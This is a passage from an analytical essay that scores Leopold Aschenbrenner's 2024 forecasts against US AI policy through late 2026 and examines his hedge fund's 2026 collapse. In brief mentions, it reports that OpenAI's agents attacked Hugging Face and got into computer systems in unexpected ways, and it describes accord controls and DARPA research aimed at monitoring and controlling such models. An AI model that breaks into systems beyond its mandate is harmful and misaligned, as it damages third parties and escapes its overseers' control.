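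The administration and Aschenbrenner disagree about the goal of the race. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in AGORA's online copy of its policy sections, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The administration mainly wants the rest of the world to run American models on American chips, and it considers slow adoption at home a bigger obstacle than any shortage of good models. That kind of race can go on for decades as each side gains and loses customers, whereas the race Aschenbrenner describes ends within a few years, when one country's AI begins to improve itself.

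The plan matches Aschenbrenner's advice most closely on electricity. It promises to exempt many data centres from lengthy environmental reviews, open federal land to them and connect new power sources to the grid more quickly. It says that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid, a comparison Aschenbrenner also made. The day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 MW.

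Aschenbrenner would have liked the plan much less on security, his first priority. It has one short recommendation on the subject, that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies work with AI developers to protect their innovations from hackers and disloyal staff. It sets no standard, deadline or budget for this. The administration is far stricter about data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies, which must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly RAND's level 5. Officials evidently expect such attacks, but they require protection against them only at sites that hold government secrets, not where companies train their best models.

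The administration also encourages companies to publish model weights, because American models that anyone can download might become the world's standard. Once a company publishes a model's weights, spies don't need to steal them. Aschenbrenner accepted publishing the weights of models about two years behind the best, but the administration lets each company decide when to publish.

The administration's plans for allies also differ from Aschenbrenner's. He wanted a small group of democracies to build superintelligence together and share control of it. The administration offers American chips, models and software to any country willing to join its "AI alliance", and expects its partners to copy American export controls. The partners would be customers with no say in the technology's development.

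Two smaller recommendations are closer to Aschenbrenner's concerns. DARPA would lead research on how AI systems work internally and how to control them, since developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. The Defense Department would arrange priority access to cloud computing in a national emergency.

### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

In January 2025, on his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The companies planned to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. The New Atlantis compared the yearly amount with peak spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which would be about $100 billion a year in today's economy, and wrote that Stargate looked like a step towards the project Aschenbrenner expected.

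The sums are comparable, but private investors supply the money for Stargate and own the result. The government's main contribution was publicity and a promise to remove obstacles. One of the first investors was MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, which Aschenbrenner would have kept out of the group building AGI. Stargate therefore supports his forecast of how much companies would spend, but it is much weaker evidence for his forecast that the state would take charge.

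The government itself used the Manhattan Project comparison in November 2025, when Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he declares that America is in a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials also compared the mission with the Apollo program, according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025).

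The order tells the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models into one platform for researchers. AI agents would use the platform to test hypotheses and run automated laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. It had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show a first version of the platform working on one of them. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the aim is to double the productivity of American research.

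Genesis uses AI for science, whereas The Project would build AGI. The order does not merge laboratories or move researchers to a guarded site, and several of its instructions apply only "subject to available appropriations", meaning money Congress has already approved. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to approve trillions. If Genesis succeeds, it might still help turn faster research into new materials and machines, the stage he worried less about.

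### Selling chips to China

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced American chips freely, most countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries remained shut out. Of recent policies, this one looked most like Aschenbrenner's plan, which had an inner circle of democracies, a wider group of partners and a set of excluded rivals. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025.

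Two months later, in the Action Plan, the administration called for tighter enforcement of the remaining controls. It proposed checking the location of advanced chips and restricting exports of more components of chipmaking machines, and it described "denying our foreign adversaries access" to AI computing as a matter of national security. In December, however, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 officials began judging licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that they should refuse them.

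An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, the chip Aschenbrenner used as his unit for measuring clusters, and has more memory. A million H200s would match the largest cluster he forecast for 2026. The US government can license far fewer than that, and it has kept Nvidia's newest chips off the Chinese market. But his plan relies on computing power to put America so far ahead that China would accept a permanent cap, and each licence reduces that lead.

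Officials who defended the sales argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which would then improve faster. That argument makes sense if the race is for customers, but it makes little sense if superintelligence is a few years away and will decide who dominates the world. No government with that belief would help its rival build superintelligence in exchange for a quarter of the sale price. The chip decisions are therefore fairly good evidence that, whatever its rhetoric, the administration does not share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes.

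### The threat to Anthropic

The government came closest to seizing control of an AI lab during a contract dispute. In 2025 Anthropic signed a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude became the first leading AI model that officials cleared for classified networks. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

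Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply, or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain, which would hurt its business with defence contractors. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. When Anthropic refused, the administration applied the label, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures.

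Aschenbrenner was right that the state would not simply accept a chief executive's decisions about a technology it considered militarily important. But the officials wanted to use an existing product on their own terms, not to build AGI or protect its secrets. When the company refused, they pushed it away instead of absorbing it.

The dispute also bears on Patel's question of why a president would be a safer owner of superintelligence than a private company. Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate company with other customers and access to the courts. Researchers inside a merged government project would have found it much harder to refuse.

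### Calls to slow down

*IV. The Project* lists an AI "autonomously hacking critical systems" among the frightening demonstrations that Aschenbrenner thought might change minds in Washington. OpenAI's agents came close to that when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though Hugging Face is hardly critical infrastructure.

The alarm that followed was strongest among people in the industry. In a letter that July, laboratory staff had already raised the question of pacing development. In September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman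 agreed and promised the same for OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are, and wanted researchers to leave the "default path". Wang had already raised concerns about superintelligence in the 2025 proposal he co-wrote for deterring such projects by sabotage.

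Aschenbrenner had foreseen that companies would have to coordinate to slow down, but he relied on a government project to achieve that coordination. Amodei instead asked for an agreement between companies, which would keep competing while outsiders checked on them.

Trump rejected slowing down, saying in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). In November, according to VOA, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. By then the public argument was about whether to slow the companies down. Neither Trump nor Ansari was asking for the merged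 national project that Aschenbrenner expected a frightened US government to demand.

### Talks with China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents as well. China described the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

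The name of the dialogue can mislead anyone who has read Aschenbrenner, because American officials who talk about superintelligence may now mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot. Trump now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that he said he was banning the term "artificial intelligence" after The Wall Street Journal did not adopt his new one.

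*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russia's state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explaining in November that the talks were meant to let either country quickly warn the other about a serious incident, and to let both compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA notes that no written statement included this. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

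Aschenbrenner objected that one side would cheat on an early deal. That objection applies to a cap on computing power or a halt to development, but not to a warning channel, since a government gains little by cheating on one. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, while the arms race was still going on. So far the US and China have agreed only on measures that, like a hotline, neither side would gain much by cheating on, so their talks have not tested his view that a serious limit would fail.

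### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord, which he called morally binding. The Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) lists the main promises. Each company would set up internal controls to monitor what its AI can do, create a team to run them, work with independent auditors, and appoint an independent committee to oversee the team.

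Listed companies use the same tools to stop managers from falsifying the accounts. These tools are suited to dangers that a company may be tempted to hide, such as a model that misbehaves in testing. They would do much less against a foreign intelligence service, which was Aschenbrenner's main worry.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

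In October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members adopted a charter in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told laboratories to report incidents. The 120 days end around mid-February 2027.

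An intelligence chief now leads American AI policy, which fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security agencies would get involved. But Clayton's force advises and coordinates, and has no laboratory, computing cluster or researchers of its own.

The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal gangs and companies that misuse AI. This could help against theft, since prosecutors might bring more cases like Linwei Ding's. But prosecutors act after files are stolen, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the government to help prevent the theft.

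### Scoring the political forecasts

| What Aschenbrenner expected or urged | Position in early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government clears the way for power and data centres | Faster permits, federal land | Largely adopted |
| A frightening demonstration of AI | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Happened |
| Fear in Washington around 2026–27 | Alarm among executives and some in Congress, but not from Trump | Partly happened |
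| Laboratories lock down weights and secrets | Offers of help, no required standard | Barely begun |
| Clusters stay in America and close allies | American companies also build in the Gulf | Not adopted |
| Democracies build AGI together | Trade deals with individual countries | Not adopted |
| Leading laboratories merge | Six companies sign an accord and keep competing | Not yet |
| Congress votes trillions | Private investors pay | Not yet |
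| A deal with China after a clear lead | Early talks, and more chip sales | Reverse order |

The administration has mostly adopted the measures that large technology companies also wanted, though the companies disagree on some policies. Anthropic, for example, has opposed selling advanced chips to China. Faster permits save the companies money, while strict vetting, a merger and a ban on chip sales would cost at least some of them a great deal. A government that feared losing a race to superintelligence would probably have accepted some of those costs. This suggests the administration wants American companies to win business and sees China as their main competitor.

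*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* similarly found, using evidence up to May 2026, that his forecasts about technology and energy had done well and his political ones badly. It attributed the difference to his method of extending past trends. This works for spending on chips, which follows fairly steady trends, but governments change course with elections and the opinions of individual leaders.

Aschenbrenner's forecast could still prove right, because he wrote that The Project would be under way by "late 26/27/28" and that period has only just begun. His comparison with the atomic bomb also allows for a long delay, since the full effort to build the bomb began 26 months after Roosevelt's uranium committee first met. If the Super Intelligence Force is the modern equivalent of that committee, the same delay would put the start of a real project in December 2028, the last month that fits his forecast.

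Aschenbrenner's safer prediction, that the state would become involved in some form, has already partly come true through defence contracts, an intelligence chief in charge of policy and agreed rules for testing. His bolder prediction of a merged national effort is no closer to happening than when he made it. That effort would also need money from Congress, and Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate the companies' dealings with Trump.

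### Did his work cause any of this?

Aschenbrenner is more likely to have influenced a policy if officials did not already want it before June 2024, if it includes something he argued for and few others did, or if someone who drafted it has named him.

Talk of winning a race with China fails the first check, because a national commission had used the same language in 2021. So does the push for electricity, which Trump was promising in June 2024 and which every company building data centres wanted. The Manhattan Project comparison was older too, and there was a separate reason to use it for Genesis, since the Energy Department and its laboratories grew out of the original project. In October 2024, four months after *Lock Down the Labs*, President Biden signed a memorandum that made protecting American AI developers from foreign spies an intelligence priority. But he had ordered officials to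 prepare a national security memorandum on AI in October 2023.

The second check counts most clearly against Aschenbrenner. The government has adopted none of his distinctive proposals, which were to put strong security before anything else, merge the laboratories, and build a large lead and then make China an offer. On the third check, neither the Action Plan's policy sections nor the Genesis order mentions him.

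Aschenbrenner may have influenced policy without leaving a public trace, by privately persuading officials to take AGI seriously. *Against Aschenbrenner* argued in 2024 that people like him had helped turn other issues into matters of national security, so critics should not dismiss his essays as talk. Those cases show that such influence is possible, but only the officials could confirm it here. Fortune also describes some influence in the other direction, counting the existing idea of an arms race with China among the reasons for Aschenbrenner's rise.

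Aschenbrenner's effect on people who write about policy is easier to document. *America's Superintelligence Project*, the 2025 report on a possible national programme, links in its notes to his essays, to Ivanka Trump's post recommending them and to the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project. A Free Press article about who should control AI opens with his warnings of June 2024.

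## Does his hedge fund change how the argument should be read?

Aschenbrenner published his forecasts while he was starting a firm to bet on them. If people believed AGI was near, investors would be more likely to trust him with their money, and the shares he planned to buy would be more likely to rise. He did not hide the firm. Patel mentioned it in the first minute of the interview, and they discussed it for eleven minutes near the end.

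### Why an investment firm?

Patel asked why anyone who expected AGI within a few years would start an investment firm. Aschenbrenner's first reason was that he expected the decade after an intelligence explosion to be wild, and thought "capital will really matter" then. Few investors took AGI seriously in 2024, so he thought those who did might make a hundred times their money once everyone else caught on.

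His other reason was independence, since most people who saw AGI coming worked at the laboratories or in other jobs where they could not speak freely. He wanted the firm to be a "brain trust" that would invest, speak in public and advise important people. When Patel mentioned that Peter Thiel's hedge fund had been described as a think tank inside a hedge fund, Aschenbrenner said he would try to build the same thing, though he noted that Thiel's fund "blew up".

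His first backers were Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, technology investor Nat Friedman, and Friedman's partner Daniel Gross. He hired Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who had once worked for Thiel's fund, as director of research (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*).

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he would have to make his bets in the right order. Nvidia had been the obvious first bet, because AI already made up a large part of its business. Makers of memory chips and suppliers of power came next, and Google would follow once AI added significantly to its revenue. Eventually he would bet against bonds, because he saw a serious chance that explosive growth would push inflation-adjusted interest rates above 10 per cent by 2030. He would also have to predict correctly whether the government would nationalise the AI laboratories.

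Patel pointed out that some investors in the dot-com boom were right about the internet and still lost money because of bad timing. Aschenbrenner replied that "not blowing up is task number one and two". He said the firm had to be able to survive a few wrong calls, such as a year in which AI stagnated.

### From $225 million to $45 billion

Aschenbrenner had raised $225 million by July 2024, according to Mint. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’*, citing The New York Times, says he launched the fund with $100 million. Both figures could be right if he raised more money soon after the launch.

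He named the fund Situational Awareness, after the essays. In the first half of 2025 it gained 47 per cent after fees, and by October it managed more than $1.5 billion. Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that the fund had about $5.5 billion in American shares and related investments by early 2026. The largest was in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. He had also bought shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and in bitcoin miners with large supplies of electricity.

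Aschenbrenner also bet against software companies, expecting AI to replace their products. He sold their shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Watson's *Was die Geschichte von Leopold Aschenbrenner über den Zustand der KI-Blase sagt* reports that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America lent him more and more money to increase his bets.

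In late July 2026, Aschenbrenner reported a gain of 439 per cent for the first half of the year and invited investors to add money by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Within days, he was selling whatever he could. Most reports put the fund's peak at about $45 billion.

### The collapse of July 2026

In July, memory chip and data centre shares fell while software shares rose, so Aschenbrenner lost on both sides of his portfolio. His lenders demanded more collateral. He sold shares to raise it, which pushed their prices down further, and rival traders who had worked out what he owned bet that he would have to sell more. He compared this to a bank run.

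*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also tried to sell part of his private holdings, including $3.5 billion of his stake in Anthropic, but the deal fell apart. On 30 July Citadel, Ken Griffin's much larger hedge fund, bought most of his publicly traded shares at more than 10 per cent below their market price. Aschenbrenner repaid his lenders and kept the Anthropic stake, which the failed deal would have sharply reduced.

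That day he told investors in a letter, seen by Reuters, that the fund had lost 67 per cent in July but was still up 80 per cent for the year. He admitted that the firm had come "closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us" (Sen and Saini, 2026).

### Figures that seem to conflict

A fund can lose two thirds of its value in a month and still be up for the year if it has risen enough beforehand. The reported percentages for 2026 are consistent with one another:

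| Up to the end of | Reported result | Value of $100 invested on 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| May | Up 270% since January | $370 |
| June | Up 439% since January | $539 |
| July | Down 67% in the month | $178 |
| September | Down 65% in the quarter | $189 |

The May figure comes from The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*. The last row matches what Aschenbrenner said, that the fund was up 88.5 per cent for the year through September. But an investor who joined in July had lost about 65 per cent. If the fund was up 1,000 per cent by the end of May, as The Wall Street Journal reported, someone who invested at the launch had about five and a half times their money.

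The dollar amounts are harder to reconcile. A 67 per cent loss would reduce $45 billion to about $15 billion, but most reports say about $10 billion remained. Entrepreneur, again citing The New York Times, gives $30 billion at the start of July and roughly $8 billion at the end. If the fund started July with $30 billion of investors' money, a 67 per cent loss would leave $10 billion. The $45 billion therefore probably includes shares he bought with borrowed money. In that case his investors lost about $20 billion, not the $35 billion reported in The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion*.

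Reports also disagree about how much he borrowed. Roytburg says he was leveraged three to four times. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* gives Aschenbrenner's own figures for the start of July, which were $1.60 of shares owned and $1 sold short for every dollar of capital.

Both could be right, because leverage rises as a fund loses money. Suppose a fund with $100 of capital owned $160 of shares and had sold another $100 short. If the shares it owned fell by 30 per cent and the shares it had sold short rose by 20 per cent, it would lose $48 and $20, leaving $32. The shares it owned would be worth $112, or 3.5 times its capital, although it had bought nothing new. This is only an illustration, because Aschenbrenner sold shares along the way, but the 68 per cent loss is close to what he reported.

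Klotter (2026), in *Nicht schon wieder*, says the fund's value fell by 92 per cent, from $20.24 billion to $1.58 billion, between two quarterly filings with the American securities regulator. This is misleading because the filings cover only certain American securities and omit private holdings such as the Anthropic stake. The reported total fell mainly because Citadel had bought most of the shares.

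### The fund at the end of November

By late November the fund managed just over $10 billion, mostly in private companies. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts the fund's Anthropic stake at about $5 billion, roughly half of the total. Aschenbrenner bought into Anthropic in February 2025, when the company was worth just over $60 billion, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Kurz vor dem Anthropic-IPO*. Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026 at a value of up to $1.4 trillion.

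He had also gone back to buying AI shares. At the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that sells computing power. SharonAI's shares fell 58 per cent in October, though Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* says that he might have sold some before then.

In a letter dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner told investors that he was looking for a chief risk officer and was not accepting new money for now. He had stopped borrowing and short selling, but expected to short again one day and might borrow again at lower levels (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). The Financial Times had reported that he was already discussing new loans with banks and might raise more money in 2027. *Označoval se za proroka umělé inteligence. Ve čtyřiadvaceti přišel o miliardy*,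 in the Czech weekly Respekt, says the US securities regulator is investigating the collapse and nobody has accused him of breaking the law.

### Did the fund give him a reason to exaggerate?

Some of his former colleagues at OpenAI told Goldman in 2025 that he had turned hype into a pitch for investors. Others thought his forecasts were right but disapproved of him using them to raise money while encouraging a race with China. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement added that a fund of this size speeds up AI by supplying capital. This point applies more to his private investments than to the shares he bought on the stock market, because the money for those usually goes to the previous owner.

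Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate Sholto Douglas defended him, describing his approach as "literally putting my money where my mouth is" to win credibility in finance. A spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund. This is good evidence that he believes his forecasts, but it doesn't make them more accurate. He was 22, had just turned down nearly $1 million in OpenAI equity, and at first had far more to gain from the fund than to lose. He repeated to Patel a friend's joke that the firm left him "perfectly hedged", because if AGI did not come he would still be young and clever. That would not protect his investors from losses.

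Aschenbrenner almost certainly did not invent his forecasts to sell the fund. A document he shared in 2023, which OpenAI cited when it fired him, already mentioned planning for AGI by 2027–28. The fund is more likely to have affected how confidently he states his views and how willing he is to revise them. Investors who wanted a cautious forecaster would have gone elsewhere, and if he publicly changed his mind about AGI, his clients would have a reason to leave.

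Aschenbrenner's financial motive also varies from claim to claim. He gains if people expect more spending on chips and power, and the race with China is a popular reason to spend more. He gains much less from telling the laboratories to adopt expensive security. The Project could cost him money, since a government that merged the laboratories might leave Anthropic's shareholders with much less. He put half of the fund into Anthropic, which suggests that he does not expect the government to take the company's profits soon, though a joint venture of the kind he described might let shareholders keep them.

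His newer forecasts deserve more suspicion than the essays did. He now predicts that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, about fifteen times its current level, and that Claude will automate 95 per cent of the company's research by November 2027. He is married to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50 per cent after his letter praising its prospects circulated online. In 2024 he did not have a following that could move a share price like that. But his forecasts have dates and numbers, so anyone can check them within about a year.

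### What the returns can and cannot show

The fund's early gains support his forecast that companies would spend enormous sums on AI infrastructure, and that forecast has held up well. The gains are weaker evidence for his prediction of AGI. Memory-chip makers earn the same from a data centre whether its owner is building superintelligence or a better chatbot, so an investor who expected only useful office software could have bought the same shares.

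A fund this concentrated also makes fewer independent bets than its list of holdings suggests, because most AI shares rise and fall together. Its two years of gains are therefore closer to one successful prediction than to dozens. Luck played a part too. Early in 2025 the fund reported $459 million in Intel call options, which gain value when the share price rises. Intel's shares later climbed after the US government and Nvidia invested in the company. Goldman notes that observers disagreed about whether this was skill or timing.

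His bets against software companies were a more direct test of whether AI could do office work, because they would pay off if customers dropped those companies' products. The bets lost money in July, but one month of share prices is weak evidence of what AI will do to the industry.

The fund's returns are almost no evidence about espionage, China's intentions or a government project. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and AI shares fell, the fund bought more, correctly judging that demand for chips would keep growing. That trade would have made the same profit whether DeepSeek had invented its methods or stolen them. The fund could also profit from a data centre boom driven by competition between American companies, even if China had no interest in racing.

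The July losses don't refute the infrastructure forecast either, since companies were still increasing their spending while the shares fell. Borrowing and concentration turned a fall in prices into the near-collapse of the fund. An investor who owned the same shares without debt could have kept them, and some recovered soon after Aschenbrenner sold. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) concludes that the problem was risk management, not the thesis. That is a little too generous, because the October falls also hurt investors who had not borrowed. Aschenbrenner wrote that July "should have been a 50%+ drawdown", so he thought the fund would have lost at least half its value even if he had handled it better.

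The investor Cliff Asness told The Free Press, "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly formula gives the share of your money to stake on each of a long series of bets to make it grow as fast as possible. For a bet that either doubles your stake or loses it, the share is twice your chance of winning, minus one. With a 60 per cent chance, you would stake 20 per cent, and six wins in ten bets would turn $100 into about $122. If you mistakenly believed your chance was 80 per cent, you would stake 60 per cent, and the same six wins would leave you with about $43.

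A forecaster can therefore be right more often than not and still lose most of his money by being too sure of himself. Aschenbrenner knew the danger and had told Patel that a fund like his must be "really, really careful" about its overall risk. He still let the margin of safety disappear when the market was rising and his lenders were willing to extend credit. His plan for superintelligence relies on American leaders to keep a margin of safety and use it to proceed cautiously while a rival catches up. A hedge fund is a poor model of a government, so his failure is only weak evidence against the plan, but it shows how hard such a margin is to keep, even for someone who has argued for it.
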